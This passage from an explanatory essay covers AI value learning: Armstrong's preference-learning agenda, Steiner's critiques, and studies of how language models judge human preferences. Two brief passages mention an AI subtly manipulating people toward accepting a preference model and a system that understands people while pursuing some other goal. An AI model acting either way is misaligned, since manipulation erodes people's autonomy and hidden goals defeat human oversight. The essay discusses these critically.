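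The agenda handles false beliefs in a similar way. If someone wants to date a particular person because they think it would make them happy and respected, the machine records happiness and respect as the preferences, and would steer them away from that person if the belief was wrong. This gives an answer to de Font-Reaulx's question about the smoker who thinks smoking is harmless.

Meta-preferences can also apply to themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is itself simple, so a machine that followed it might give it more and more weight. "I want complexity in my values" could undermine itself, because it is simple too. To prevent this, Armstrong would have the designer fix an initial method of combining preferences, which some meta-preferences could then modify in limited ways. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete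 preferences. Working through the example suggested that there might be a cleaner way to combine preferences.

Armstrong gave this route at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches. He saw no large conceptual holes in it, but added that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference could have said the same about their plan to develop AI over a summer.

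One reader valued the existence of positive conscious experiences but had no way to tell which physical systems have them, and did not see how standard machine learning could extend that preference to every possible world. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this.

Another reader asked about Armstrong's suggestion that an AI might subtly manipulate people towards accepting U_H. Armstrong explained that people tend to rebel when a machine tells them what their true preferences are. The reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the machine less. Manipulation would also destroy evidence, because someone's agreement that U_H is right shows very little if the machine has arranged it. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* describes the general problem as unsolved. People's goals are under-determined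 and open to influence, and a principled line between good counsel and manipulation is very hard to draw.

Charlie Steiner, who also worked on value learning, preferred Armstrong's agenda to most proposals but thought it specified too much by hand. Researchers in image recognition had long built systems from features and reasoning steps that people could understand, and much larger networks with almost no such design eventually outperformed those systems. Steiner compared designing a value learner in this much detail to drawing the blueprint of a dam before learning how water and steel behave. He was especially doubtful about meta-preferences, since people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine followed them. Armstrong's method collects many isolated comparisons and has no lasting model of the person to keep them consistent.

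Steiner also considered a shortcut in which a machine learns to predict both what its sensors record and what people type, and so picks up human concepts from the text. He expected this to fail if the machine had enough data and computing power. In his view, human values appear only within a narrow range of descriptions, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. A machine scored only on its predictions will move towards lower, more exact levels, where its concepts will no longer match people's. He allowed that there might still be a way to "cheat" in practice.

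One commenter thought Steiner was too confident, because human brains also encode concepts differently, yet a visitor to a foreign country can learn what people there value. The commenter proposed that the machine find every reasonable way of extending its examples, invent cases where these give different answers, and ask people about them. Steiner doubted that people could reliably explain their values this way, and thought that even a perfect copy of human answers would not be good enough for deciding the far future. Asking would work better for narrower questions, such as whether someone would rather drink less coffee.

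Armstrong argued that because empathy is instinctive and hard to spell out, programmers would have to build it in deliberately. A commenter replied that recognising cats is also instinctive and hard to spell out, yet general learning methods do it better than anything designed for cats. Armstrong said he was willing to believe that the same methods could learn human theory of mind from the right data, though human preferences would still be underdefined.

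### What language models have picked up

Large language models learn from a great deal of text in which people explain each other's behaviour. To continue a sentence such as "She snatched her hand off the stove because", a model has to reproduce the explanation a human writer would give. This training does not contradict the theorem, because the text contains human judgements as well as human behaviour, and those judgements supply the normative assumptions that behaviour lacks.

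The best evidence on how closely the models' judgements match people's comes from Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*. They tested five models from 2024 on two tasks. In one, they asked each model to predict which of two gambles a person would choose, and compared its predictions with people's choices in 9,831 problems.

The other task came from a psychology experiment in which people looked at 47 choices and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked an item, X. Choosing one candy, X, over a pair of others suggests a strong liking for X, since the chooser gave up a second candy to get it. Choosing one electric shock over two suggests much less. The models compared the choices two at a time, and the researchers combined the answers into a ranking. The table gives the results for GPT-4o when prompted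 to reason step by step, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect match.

| GPT-4o's task | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Predict choices between gambles | What people chose | 0.61 |
| Predict choices between gambles | The gamble with the higher average payoff | 0.94 |
| Judge preferences from choices of candy | People's judgements | 0.97 |
| Judge preferences from choices of shocks | People's judgements | 0.87 |

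GPT-4o's judgements about people were much like those people make, but its predictions of their choices were mediocre. It predicted that they would take the option with the higher average payoff almost every time, but people's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. When the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what humans had done.

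People also seem to interpret others as more rational than the gambling data show them to be. Their rankings of the 47 choices correlated at 0.98 with a model that treats the chooser as noisily rational, at least for candy. This casts some doubt on Armstrong's claim that P has a good predictive record because it evolved with E. The comparison is indirect, because Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the gambles, but they do cite earlier work in which people expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than they were themselves.

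An assistant with this version of E would make the same error. Suppose someone takes a guaranteed $45 over an even chance of $100. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so a model that expects people to maximise their average winnings will wrongly predict that the person gambles. It may then infer that the person has a good reason to value certainty, when they would call the choice a mistake if someone showed them the calculation. Liu and colleagues suggest training some models to match how people behave and others to match how people expect each other to behave. To infer values, a learner would need to know about both.

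The experiment could not show whether GPT-4o would have found the sign by itself, because the prompt said whether the items were candies (pleasant) or shocks (unpleasant). The human participants knew this too. More capable models matched people's judgements more closely. For candy, the match rose from 0.66 in the smallest model to 0.97 in GPT-4o, so today's models may do better still on the harder case of shocks.

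*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) shows where a system can get the sign of a preference, meaning whether an agent wants something or wants to avoid it. Its system observes an agent walking towards one of several restaurants, some of which may be closed, and has to infer which food the agent prefers. A language model proposes possible preferences and estimates which move would be most likely under each. The system then favours the preferences that best predict the observed moves. When the language model predicts that someone who prefers a restaurant will probably walk towards it, it assumes that the agent is competent at getting what it wants. This assumption comes from human writing, because the agent's movements could not have provided it.

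Human onlookers may not need a theory of this kind, because they can use their own brains as a model and ask what they would want in the other person's place. This method would be less reliable for a language model. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models on choices between standard and premium versions of products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after a hint that the purchase was a treat as after a hint that it was routine. People shift in the same direction, and the paper tests the theory that they do so because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. Only 13 of 50 combinations of model and hint (26%) showed both changes, and 12% showed the opposite of both. A model that consulted its own choices might therefore correctly predict that someone would buy the expensive jam, but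 be wrong about what they valued in it.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise reports that reasoning models, unless instructed otherwise, consistently choose whatever maximises their expected gains. Both papers measure what models choose for themselves, which may not match how they judge people. For example, a person who loves gambling can still tell that a friend hates it.

These results count against a strong version of Steiner's worry, at least for the models tested. Systems trained largely to predict text did not abandon human concepts for a lower level of description, and one of them ranked strangers' preferences almost exactly as people do. Steiner's prediction was about machines with far more data and computing power, so it may still come true. The models also share the limits Armstrong saw in E. Little human writing deals with people who can edit their own minds, and a model that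 learned mostly from American writers would probably judge Miller's lawyer as the American did.

A system can also judge people accurately without caring about them. A prison guard who has stopped seeing the prisoners as people can still recognise that one of them is trying to escape, and use that knowledge to stop him. Similarly, a language model might answer correctly that the person at the two doors wants warmth, while the system it belongs to pursues some other goal. The system's developers have to make the judgement guide what the system does. They do this partly by having people rate the system's replies. A rater who decides which of two replies is more helpful makes the same kind of judgement as the programmers who labelled clickbait.
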